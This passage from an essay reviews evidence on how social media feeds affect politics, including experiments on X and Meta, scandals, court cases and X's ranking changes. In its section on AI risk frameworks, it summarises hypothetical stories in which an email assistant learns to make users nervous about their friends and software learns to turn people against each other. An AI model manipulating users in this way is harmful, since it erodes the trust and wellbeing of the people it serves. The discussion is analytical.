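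Switching the ranking on also changed whom people followed. For example, a woman who switches from the chronological feed to the ranked one might see posts about border crossings by an activist she has never heard of, and follow him. If she later switches back, his posts will still appear, because the chronological feed shows the accounts she follows.

Consistent with this explanation, people who had moved to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers then compared what both groups saw, or would have seen, in a chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (about 60%) higher for those who had used the ranked feed. Before the experiment, the two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way.

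Switching off the ranking did not change the kinds of account people followed or the political lean of those accounts. This could explain why people's opinions did not change either. They had presumably started following these accounts long before the study, and going back to the chronological feed did not remove them.

In the first table, people new to the ranked feed resembled its long-term users after seven weeks, both in their priorities and in their views of Zelensky. This is what one would expect if the ranking had shifted the long-term users' attitudes earlier and its effect had then levelled off. But the two groups differ in other ways, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

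Differences between the two starting groups are the main weakness in the explanation. Gauthier and colleagues assigned the new feeds at random, but participants had chosen their original feeds. People who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. The researchers gave some participants more weight in the analysis so that the two groups matched on these traits, and the asymmetry remained.

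The analysis could not adjust for unmeasured traits. For example, people who change a default setting may care more about control and may respond differently to the same posts. An experiment could separate the two explanations by moving users of the chronological feed to the ranked feed for seven weeks and then returning a random half. If followed accounts sustain the effect, those who return to the chronological feed should keep their new views.

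Another puzzle is that opinions moved among Republicans and Independents even though ranking raised the conservative share of their political posts only from 52.4% to 54.2%. Among Democrats, the share rose from 5.4% to 9.3%. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people already open to conservative messages are more easily persuaded by them. The replacement of news outlets by activists may also have contributed. The experiment switched the whole ranking at once, so it can't show which change in content had the effect.

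### Raising and lowering hostile posts

Experimenters can isolate one kind of content by re-ranking a feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 under a different title. They recruited American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a desktop and whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. Of these, 1,256 completed the ten-day study in the summer of 2024.

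A browser extension intercepted each person's ranked feed, and a language model scored the political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed before the researchers changed anything.

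After three days of observation, the extension began to alter some people's feeds, while control groups kept theirs unchanged. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics. Everyone rated the opposing party before and after, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
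|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, surveys inside the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, surveys inside the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

Both experiments moved feelings in the expected direction, and the effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Three-quarters of participants reported noticing no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

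Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to at least three years of growth in partisan animosity in the United States. The comparison conveys the size of the effect, but nobody knows how long the effect lasted because the last survey came one day after the experiment. The changes in anger and sadness had already disappeared by then.

These effects are hard to relate to the amount of exposure. Removing an average of 85 hostile posts a day warmed feelings by about as much as adding 11 a day cooled them. Perhaps a few added posts from outside a person's usual feed stand out more than dozens of familiar ones. The intervals around the estimates are also so wide that one true effect could be several times the other.

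### Removing political ads

The skewed delivery of political ads matters less if the ads don't change anyone's mind or behaviour. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*) tested whether they do, using 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, as part of the joint project with Meta. For the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced all political ads with other ads in the feeds of a random group on each platform. For another group of Facebook users, it removed only the political ads that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters.

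Facebook users in the control group, who kept their political ads, saw an average of 23 a week, although half saw nine or fewer. Each party's presidential ads went mainly to its own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds.

Ali and colleagues showed that Facebook's ad delivery can produce such a pattern, but campaigns also wanted it. Between 73% and 90% of presidential ads on Facebook, depending on the definition, used targeting based on the campaigns' own data. Under the broader definition, 46% of presidential ads asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade.

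Removing the ads had no detectable effect on any of nine main outcomes, including political knowledge, affective polarization, views of Trump, turnout and vote choice. For affective polarization and most of the other attitudes, the intervals rule out changes larger than 0.043 standard deviations. For turnout, they rule out changes above about 0.7 percentage points. (The article gives this limit as 0.0069 percentage points, but its own calculations treat such figures as proportions.)

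Two results appeared statistically significant until Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. In one, removing only the list-targeted ads was associated with more votes for Trump. The researchers attributed this result to chance because removing all political ads had no such effect.

Averages across all users could hide effects in opposite directions. If Joe Biden's ads won him two votes for every hundred Democrats who saw them, and Trump's ads did the same among Republicans, removing both sets of ads would leave the result unchanged. Allcott and colleagues therefore also estimated how much each party's ads helped it among its own supporters.

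Across both parties, the ads gained a candidate an estimated 2 net votes per 100 users (interval −0.2 to 4.2), counting a person who switches from one candidate to the other as two votes. Over the six weeks, the average user saw about 55 more presidential ads for their own party than for the other. At $25.10 per thousand views, those extra ads cost about $1.39 per user. Dividing 0.02 net votes by $1.39 gives about 14 net votes per $1,000.

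Zero lies inside the interval, but so do returns that a campaign would be delighted with. The study could not rule out that $1,000 of extra spending brought:

- up to 30 net votes, compared with about 6 in an earlier study of television ads;
- up to 8.7 additional voters;
- up to $2,208 in donations, more than twice what the ads cost.

The researchers conclude that the ads had a minimal effect at best on overall political outcomes, but that they were so cheap that even a very small effect could have made them worthwhile. The estimates apply to people who agreed to take part, in the last weeks of a bitterly contested race. Ads could have a larger effect earlier in a campaign, or in a local election where voters know little about the candidates.

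### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform measure the combined effect of its ranking, its ads and everything else on it. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users agreed to deactivate their accounts. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 to stay away for one week, so the comparison measures the effect of five additional weeks away.

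Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mostly online. Effects on affective polarization, polarization over issues, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Trump, but the estimate did not meet the standard of proof the researchers had set beforehand.

Leaving Facebook also seemed to reduce people's knowledge of general news, but it may have made them less likely to believe false stories. The title of another deactivation study, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help* (2024), reports a similar effect on knowledge.

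In a 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced an index of political polarization that combined several measures, but neither measure of affective polarization changed significantly. The 2018 and 2020 results therefore conflict less than their headline findings suggest.

### Why the experiments disagree

In both the Meta and X studies, taking the ranked feed away from people who had been using it did not detectably change their political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on X when they gave the ranked feed to people who had not been using it, but the Meta study had no such group. If the explanation based on followed accounts is right, the null results from Facebook and Instagram may partly reflect changes that happened before the study, though nobody has shown this.

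The results also depend on which attitudes are measured. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side build up over many years, and seven weeks may be too short to change them. Views on a new criminal case or a foreign war are less settled. Researchers who measured only polarization on X in 2023 would have concluded that the ranking had no political effect.

Piccardi and colleagues did change dislike of the other party in only a week, but they directly altered how much hostile content people saw. Switching to the chronological feed alters that much less. Based on Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, the switch would cut the hostile share of political posts from 46% to 38%, or by about 17%. If a 91% cut warms feelings by 2.11 points and the effect is proportional, a 17% cut would warm them by about 0.4 points. If the standard deviation of ratings is, say, 20 points, that is 0.02 standard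 deviations, less than even Guess and colleagues' experiment could reliably detect.

The experiment that added hostile posts suggests a larger effect. Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed would increase hostility by about 21%, close to the 23% increase that cooled feelings by 2.48 points. Gauthier and colleagues should probably have seen an effect of that size when they switched the ranking on, but they didn't. The two studies took place a year apart, the second during an election campaign, and X may have changed its ranking in between.

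The platforms differ as well. Political posts made up about half of what participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study saw on X, while political news and information were only a small fraction of what people saw on Facebook. X's ranking also amplified one side more than the other, intentionally or not. A ranking that amplified both sides equally might leave average opinion unchanged, even if it changed many individuals' views.

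### From individual users to an electorate

These experiments changed the feeds of only a few users, so they can't detect changes in what parties and publishers produce. Milli and colleagues point out this limit in the Meta experiment.

People also influence one another outside the feed. Suppose a man's ranked feed convinces him that crime is soaring, and he tells his sister, who is in the chronological group. Her opinion shifts too, so the two groups become more alike and the measured effect is smaller than the real one. Such influence could also spread calm instead of alarm, so we can't infer from it whether the ranking's total effect is good or bad.

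Even a very small effect can matter in a close election. If a feed moved 0.2% of voters from one candidate to the other in a state with three million voters, 6,000 people would switch, enough to overturn a majority of up to 12,000. A simple experiment in an evenly divided state would need about 980,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. If earlier survey answers explained 90% of the variation in votes, it would still need about 98,000 in each group. None of these experiments came near that size.

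An effect too small to detect may also be zero, or may favour the other candidate. Competing campaigns can also offset each other. If one party's ads gain it 10,000 votes and its rival's gain 9,000, only the difference of 1,000 affects the result. Anyone arguing that a platform decided a particular election needs evidence of the direction and size of its effect, and the width of a confidence interval is not evidence of either.

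Researchers could measure more of these wider effects by changing the feed for whole communities. A platform could choose half the towns in a country at random, give everyone there a chronological feed for a year, and compare local news, council campaigns and opinions with those in the other towns. People in the same town would influence one another under the same feed, and local publishers would have a reason to adapt to it. National parties would still write for the whole country, though. The estimates would also probably be less precise, because the experiment would compare a few hundred towns instead of tens of thousands of individuals.

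## How side effects differ from deliberate misuse

An experiment can show that a ranked feed changed people's beliefs without showing whether anyone intended it. Gauthier and colleagues measured a conservative shift on X, but their data would look the same if the company had planned it. Intent affects the remedy, because a platform can ban a propagandist but has to redesign its ranking to fix a side effect. It also affects who should answer for the harm.

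### Two ways of sorting harms

Writers on AI risk often divide it into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI unethically, as when a forger fakes a video of a minister. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue for a third category, structural risk, where a technology changes people's incentives and so causes harm even though it works as designed and nobody abuses it. Their example is Europe's railways before the First World War. Some historians think the interlocking timetables pushed governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

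A harm comes from accident or misuse if one person or organisation could have made it much less likely by behaving differently, for example if an engineer had been more careful or a user less malicious. If the danger would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural.

The test gives different results for a feed that rewards insults, depending on whose behaviour changes. The problem is structural for the parties, because a party that stops insulting its opponents loses reach to rivals that continue. The platform can reduce the harm by itself, because giving replies less weight leaves every party with less reason to insult anyone. The company may object that its users would then drift to a competitor's livelier feed, which would make the problem structural for platforms too.

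In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify large-scale harms by what the technology's creators expected and wanted. They ask a series of questions, and the first answer that fits determines the type of harm.

1. Is one identifiable group mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm was "bigger than expected".
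3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, the type is wilful indifference, where a company lets harm happen as a side effect of a goal such as profit.
5. If they did intend harm, were they acting for a state? The answer separates state weaponisation from criminal weaponisation.

Two of their invented stories resemble the cases in earlier sections. In one, an email assistant learns from users' approval that people accept its suggestions more often when it makes them nervous about their friends. A large part of the population becomes distrustful before anyone notices the pattern, so the harm is worse than expected. In the other, an example of wilful indifference, a company's software learns through automated tests to gain users by making people create problems for each other. Some employees complain, but the company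 never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy.

The two schemes classify some cases differently, and each has a gap where the other has a category.

| Situation | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking rewards insults, which nobody foresaw | Structural risk, or an accident | Worse than expected |
| The company finds out and keeps the ranking because it pays | No clear place | Wilful indifference |
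| A foreign agency buys divisive ads on the platform | Misuse | No clear place |

The last row has a gap because Critch and Russell ask what a system's creators intended. Facebook built its ad system to sell advertising, so a hostile customer does not turn it into a weapon in their sense. However, an agency that built its own propaganda software would fit the last branch.

### Four questions for any case

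Neither scheme covers both the platform and the people who use it, so it helps to put the same four questions to every case.

1. **Did anyone want the political outcome?** A good answer names someone and the result they were after.
2. **Would the effect remain if every malicious user left?** If so, banning accounts will not cure it.
3. **Does the harm help the commercial objective, or merely accompany it?** Suppose a feed earns $100 million a month. If removing insults would cut that to $97 million, the company has a reason to keep them. If revenue would stay the same, it could remove them at no loss, and their survival points to ignorance or neglect.
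4. **What did the operator know, and when?** The same ranking can be an honest mistake in one year and a choice in the next.

### Cambridge Analytica and the Russian ads

The two best-known scandals of the 2016 American election happened because people wanted a political result. Cambridge Analytica obtained data collected through a personality quiz from about 87 million Facebook profiles, and sold its services to campaigns, including Donald Trump's. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as American activists and bought about 3,000 Facebook ads for around $100,000. The money was trivial to Facebook, so these operations contributed almost nothing to its commercial objective.

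Evidence that either operation changed votes is weak. Aleksandr Kogan, the researcher who collected the quiz data, later said predictions about individuals based on it were poor. Britain's Information Commissioner, who seized the firm's servers, reported in 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly standard and that the firm's own staff had worried about exaggerated claims. More generally, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and their best estimate of the average effect on how people voted in American general elections was zero.

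The main evidence for psychological targeting comes from a 2017 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, in which ads for beauty products led to more purchases when they matched the viewer's personality. Dean Eckles and two co-authors replied that Facebook had chosen which people saw each version. The versions might therefore have reached different kinds of buyers, the delivery problem that Ali and colleagues later demonstrated with political ads.

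Facebook estimated that 10 million Americans saw the Russian ads, and that more than half of the views came after the election. About a quarter of the ads reached nobody, because the auction rated them irrelevant to everyone in their audience. The agency's unpaid posts reached more people. In a 2023 study, Gregory Eady and colleagues linked the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans to surveys from before and after the election. One per cent of the users, mostly strong Republicans who needed little persuasion, accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's accounts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Their study could have missed a small effect, and it did not cover Facebook.

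The fourth question leads to a different kind of case against Facebook. Facebook learned of the data transfer from a newspaper in December 2015 but did not suspend Cambridge Analytica until March 2018. Jurors counted over 43 million violations of New Mexico's consumer law, according to Schuettler's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026). In October a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026), or about $580 per violation. The jury found that Facebook had misled people about their data, and did not have to decide whether the ads had changed anyone's vote. It rejected the state's claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content.

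### Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission called for the country's top generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for spreading hate in a country where most users thought of it as the internet, and called the company's response "slow and ineffective".

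Some of the hatred came from a deliberate campaign. In October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that up to 700 people had worked on a secret military operation that ran pages about pop stars and beauty queens and then filled them with propaganda. UN investigators later tied 43 pages to a single military network, though many had no visible link to the army. The soldiers' aim was political, and their campaign is a clear case of misuse.

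Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's ranking, built to hold attention, actively promoted posts that incited violence, and that the company had ample warning. Local activists complained to the company repeatedly from 2012 onwards. In 2014 a false rape accusation that spread on Facebook set off deadly riots in Mandalay. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for the company could speak Burmese.

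In 2018 Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief. It also agreed with a report it had commissioned, which found that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. When Amnesty published its own report, Meta said it supported efforts to hold the army accountable and pointed to the safety measures it had since taken in the region. It did not accept legal responsibility for the violence.

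Removing the soldiers would have removed much of the propaganda, but nationalist monks and ordinary users also posted hatred, and engagement ranking would have treated their posts the same way. Nobody has measured how much further ranking spread the posts. Amnesty relied on interviews and on internal company research that mostly concerned other countries, and the persecution of the Rohingya began decades before Facebook existed. The answer to the third question is also mixed. The ranking was meant to hold attention, and angry posts did, but Myanmar was so poor that it probably brought in little advertising revenue. The lack of Burmese-speaking staff looks more like neglect of a small market than an attempt to protect profits there.

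### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending and did much of his campaigning on TikTok. On 6 December, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, shortly after the president released intelligence files about it.

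The files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. They also reported that one businessman had paid $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu. Payments to influencers, and posts that did not disclose them, are the best-documented part of the story. TikTok said it had removed small networks of fake accounts, including one that supported Georgescu and another that supported a rival. But it told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign, according to correspondence that a US House committee published in 2026.

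Who directed the effort is also in dispute. The files compared it to Russian operations elsewhere but contained no proof that Russia ran this one. In December 2024 the investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberals, a governing party, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns named in the files. In that campaign, influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters filled in Georgescu's name. If Snoop's account is right, the party paid for publicity that helped an opponent. In 2025 Romanian prosecutors accused Russia of a wider campaign of interference.

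There is good evidence that people paid for covert promotion, weaker evidence of a vast network of fake accounts, and no evidence that isolates the effect of either on the election result. Paid comments can make a video look popular, and a recommender that prioritizes engagement will then show it to people who have never heard of the candidate. Some of them will sincerely like it, so the view count will reflect both paid promotion and real support. TikTok has the records to compare the reach of Georgescu's videos with and without the suspicious accounts' activity.

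### Fraud in political costume

People can also deliberately misuse a platform and cause a political effect they do not care about. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* identified 63 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram that had spent $49 million on more than 150,000 political ads. One ad showed a faked Trump promising every American $5,000. Others showed faked versions of the left-wing politicians Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez making similar promises. Many ads targeted people over 65 to get them to hand over personal details or call a salesman.

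The fraudsters used politicians from both parties, which suggests that they wanted money and chose whichever face an audience trusted. Their ads still put false statements about government policy in front of many voters. In June 2025 one of these advertisers spent $637,908, more than twice as much as Andrew Cuomo, who was then running in the Democratic primary for mayor of New York. Some people presumably concluded that a president or a senator had broken a promise, though no study seems to have measured this.

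Criminals run these frauds, so the ads would disappear if the malicious users left. It is harder to say whether Meta gains from them. The $49 million is about 0.03% of the $160 billion that Meta earned from advertising in 2024 alone, too little to give it much reason to tolerate the ads. But in November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue came from ads for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, Meta also limited how much revenue the team vetting suspicious advertisers could cost the company. Meta called the estimate rough and too inclusive, and said the documents gave a selective view.

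Meta had removed ads from all 63 advertisers in the previous twelve months, and 30 were still advertising at the end of September 2025. Six spent over $1 million each before Meta disabled or deleted their accounts. Meta told the *New York Times* that it enforces its rules vigorously and that scammers keep changing their methods. Changing methods would explain scams from new accounts better than continued advertising by accounts Meta had already caught.

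### X as the hard case

Nobody can yet say with confidence whether anyone intended X's conservative tilt. It may result from replies, the mix of users since Elon Musk bought the site, or Musk's own choices.

Musk has intervened in the ranking before. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that he was annoyed that a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl got more views than his own. Engineers then worked overnight and multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. The episode shows that he was able and willing to have one account promoted, but it concerned his own popularity and doesn't show that he had the ranking changed in favour of a party.

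In an analysis of Musk's account and other prominent accounts, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts jumped around 13 July 2024, when he endorsed Trump.

| Change after the endorsement | Musk | Comparison accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views per post | +138% | +57% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% |

A gunman shot at Trump in Pennsylvania on the same day, which may explain why the other accounts gained too. Reposts of Musk's posts rose faster than views, which is hard to explain if X had only shown his posts to more uninterested people. But reposts per view rose less for him (about 42%) than for the others (61%), which would fit some extra promotion of his posts to less interested users. In a second comparison, Republican accounts gained views relative to Democratic ones but not likes or reposts. That result is more suspicious, because greater enthusiasm for Republicans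 should have raised all three. Still, the study covered few accounts, and Graham and Andrejevic could not see what X had changed, if anything.

Each explanation predicts something that a researcher with access to X's records could check.

- If the mix of users is responsible, the tilt should shrink when researchers follow the same users and the same accounts from before the purchase until now.
- If engagement is responsible, a Republican and a Democratic post that similar people like and reply to at the same rate should get the same exposure.
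- If the owner is responsible, posts with equal engagement will still get unequal exposure, and the gap should begin on the date of a change to the code, the weights or the training data.

The last check is not conclusive, because a commercial change, such as the boost for paying subscribers, can help one party by accident. Messages between staff would show why the company made the change. French prosecutors can demand such records, and in 2025 they opened a criminal investigation into whether X had manipulated its algorithm. X has denied the accusation and called the investigation politically motivated.

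The third question applies to X only if the company puts its commercial objective first. Before he bought Twitter, Musk said he did not care about the economics, and many advertisers left after the purchase. An owner who accepts losses to gain influence is pursuing a political objective. The part of the tilt that predates his ownership may have been unintended, but Twitter researchers helped publish the evidence for it, so every management since has known about it.

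### From unforeseen to tolerated

A case can move from one of Critch and Russell's types to another when the company learns of its software's effects, even if the software doesn't change. Facebook's 2018 ranking change began as "worse than expected" and became a possible case of wilful indifference once Facebook's staff had recorded what the political parties said about it. Facebook later cut the weights on civic and health posts, which counts in its favour, though it did so about a year after the staff's report.

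A written complaint does not prove that harm occurred. If a political party says the feed made it nastier, a responsible operator investigates, and its next steps should depend on what it finds. But if the law punished companies only for harms they knew about, it would reward those that never looked, because internal research can be used as evidence in court. Some laws avoid this by also covering what a company should have known. The American sex-trafficking statute at issue in the Ninth Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc.* (2026) uses that standard.

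Critics object that calling damage an "unintended" side effect sounds like an excuse when the company picked the objective, studied the results and kept the money. A similar dispute concerns the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong post, one reader pointed out that negligent but unintended harm lies between the two. Rohin Shah, who had checked the evidence on radicalization in the earlier forum debate, answered that "accident" still allows for plenty of blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to suggest that nobody in particular had done wrong.

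Under negligence law, people can be liable for harm they did not intend. A driver who reads messages at the wheel does not want to hit a cyclist, but she is liable if she does, because a careful driver would have put the phone away. Similarly, a claim that a platform was careless does not require evidence that its executives wanted riots.

A negligence claim does require a foreseeable harm and a link between the carelessness and the harm, and both are hard to show for political effects. Experiments on attitudes have produced conflicting results about when feeds change opinions. American courts also usually require an injury particular to the person suing, and a resident who thinks a feed coarsened her town's election has suffered none that her neighbours don't share. For most of the effects described in earlier sections, these are bigger obstacles than the absence of intent.

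### What the courts have decided

American platforms have a further defence in Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts disagree about whether recommending a post is part of publishing it or the platform's own act.

The most relevant decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). Two Rohingya women sued Meta for at least $150 billion on behalf of a larger group, claiming that Facebook's design promoted hateful posts because users reacted to them, and that likes and comments then encouraged people to write more. The court illustrated the claim with a hypothetical user who posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story gets more reactions, so Facebook shows it to more people, and the user stops posting recipes.

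The women sued over a side effect, without claiming that Facebook preferred hateful content, and they lost. The court held that, under its earlier decisions, matching users with posts is publishing, even when nobody asked for the posts. It did not decide whether the account of events in Myanmar was true, because the case was dismissed before trial. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026) criticizes the panel for discussing Section 230 unnecessarily, since the lower court had dismissed the case as filed too late.

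All three judges thought that earlier decisions had stretched Section 230 too far. Two of them urged the full court to reconsider whether it covers recommendations. The third, who wrote the main opinion, would deny protection to modern recommendation algorithms but distinguished them from the one Facebook allegedly used in Myanmar some fifteen years ago (MediaPost, *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*). The women asked for a rehearing, which Meta opposed in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). In a nonprecedential ruling in November, another Ninth Circuit panel applied the same rule in the trafficking case mentioned above and rejected a claim that Instagram's algorithms had connected traffickers with vulnerable people.

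Other appeals courts are divided, as Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* explains. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim that Facebook's recommendations had radicalised a mass shooter. It accepted that Facebook directs racist material to receptive users to maximise profit, but said that changing the law was up to Congress. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Third Circuit had ruled the other way in 2024, after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. It reasoned that if a platform's selection of videos counts as its own speech when it claims constitutional protection, the platform is also legally responsible for that speech. A federal court in Delaware has since applied this reasoning to a suit against Meta by the politician Mike Huckabee, over ads that falsely showed him endorsing a product.

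Plaintiffs have done better when they attack a product's design rather than the posts on it. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $3 million to a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. According to WPXI's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, the judge told jurors to ignore what she had watched, and they considered features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. They found both companies negligent and decided that the companies knew or should have known about the danger to minors. In the same week, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026), a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about risks to children.

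In August the Ninth Circuit refused to stop thousands of similar cases at an early stage. The court said Section 230 is a defence to liability but does not protect a company from being sued (Hamit, 2026, *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*). Later that month Meta settled with a group of states for $17 billion, ending a trial before Mark Zuckerberg could testify (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*).

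None of these wins concerned politics, and the same method would be hard to use in a political case. A lawyer can describe endless scrolling without mentioning any video, but a claim that ranking promoted political hatred depends on what the posts said, which makes Section 230 relevant again.

Constitutional protection of free speech complicates the distinction because it can depend on intent. On 5 August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a Californian law on addictive feeds for minors. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he compared the feeds to a mirror of users' interests and did not accept that the law restricted the platforms' speech, because the platforms were expressing no view of their own through the feeds. On that reasoning, a feed that tilts an election as a by-product of maximising clicks would have a weaker claim to protection than one whose owner uses it to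 tilt the election on purpose, since that owner could claim to be expressing an opinion.

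## Changing the objective, the weights and the rules

Fixing an unintended political effect requires changing the ranking weights, the objective, or the legal limits on what a company may do with them, because banning malicious users does not remove a side effect. Engineers can change a weight in an afternoon, but replacing the objective takes much longer. Lawmakers have mostly told companies to look for the problems themselves.

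### X's reply weight

X changed how its algorithm ranks some replies in July 2026. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, then head of product, announced a "small tweak" on 13 July to make people's posts more visible to their mutuals (accounts that follow each other). He said the algorithm had lacked information about mutuals, which made the replies feel like a "battleground" of strangers. Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* pointed out that the code X released in May already contained data on mutual follows, and that X had not explained why the data had no effect.

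On 18 August, after Epstein and colleagues published their study of replies, Bier described the change as a remedy for ragebait. According to 404 Media, he wrote that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait, so it had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post". He said this had cut ragebait by roughly 90%.

The published code shows a smaller boost. On JOPR's reading, it adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5, making it 20, four times as high. Bier may have described an addition as a multiplication. The bonus applies only to original posts by mutuals, not to their replies or reposts. Mick found the same weight of 20 in a version released after 24 November.

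The earlier example of the library photograph and the insult shows what such a bonus does. The photograph has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, and the insult has a 2% chance of each. A stranger's post keeps 75% of its score. With the August weights, and ignoring all other actions, the scores are:

| Post | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's library photograph | 0.060 | 0.090 |
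| A stranger's insult | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| A friend's insult | 0.110 | 0.410 |

The photograph now ranks above the stranger's insult, as Bier intended. But the same insult from a friend gains far more than the photograph, because the bonus still rewards posts that provoke replies. If most of a user's friends share her politics, she may see fewer attacks on her own side and more on the other. Whether that counts as less ragebait depends on how the term is defined, and Bier did not define it.

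His figure of 90% remains unverified. Protos' *Crypto Twitter is back* reports that in July he had listed more modest results, with replies up 3.15%, original posts up 1.8% and the reach of small accounts up 1.19%. None of these measures hostility, and X ran the test only from a Friday to the following Monday before releasing the change. In Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, a reporter wrote that their own feed suggested Bier's claim was wrong, but one person's feed isn't enough to test it. Repeating Epstein and colleagues' study would be a better check, but X has replaced its whole ranking model since they collected their data, so a different result might not be due to this change alone.

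X has also written rules that stop particular posts from being rewarded for replies. According to Mick, its spam software now labels posts that push people to reply, and, as described in the code, the ranking system then ignores predicted replies to those posts. He could not confirm that this last step was switched on. He also found a rule, switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes. X calls this pattern "negativity".

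Rules of this sort let a company act against hostile posts without judging their content. Judging content would expose the company to accusations of taking sides. But the rules also limit some useful posts by mistake. A flood warning gets many reposts and few likes, so fewer strangers would see it under the switched-off rule.

### Ranking by stated values

These changes all keep engagement as the objective. A more ambitious approach is to ask people what they want their feed to promote and rank posts by their answers. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built such a system for X, using the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues' questionnaire.

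1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post and scores it from 0 to 6 on every value, where 0 means that the post does not support the value and 6 means that it supports it strongly.
2. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. These weights can come from a questionnaire or from sliders on the screen.
3. The software multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by the total. Posts with equal totals stay in X's original order.

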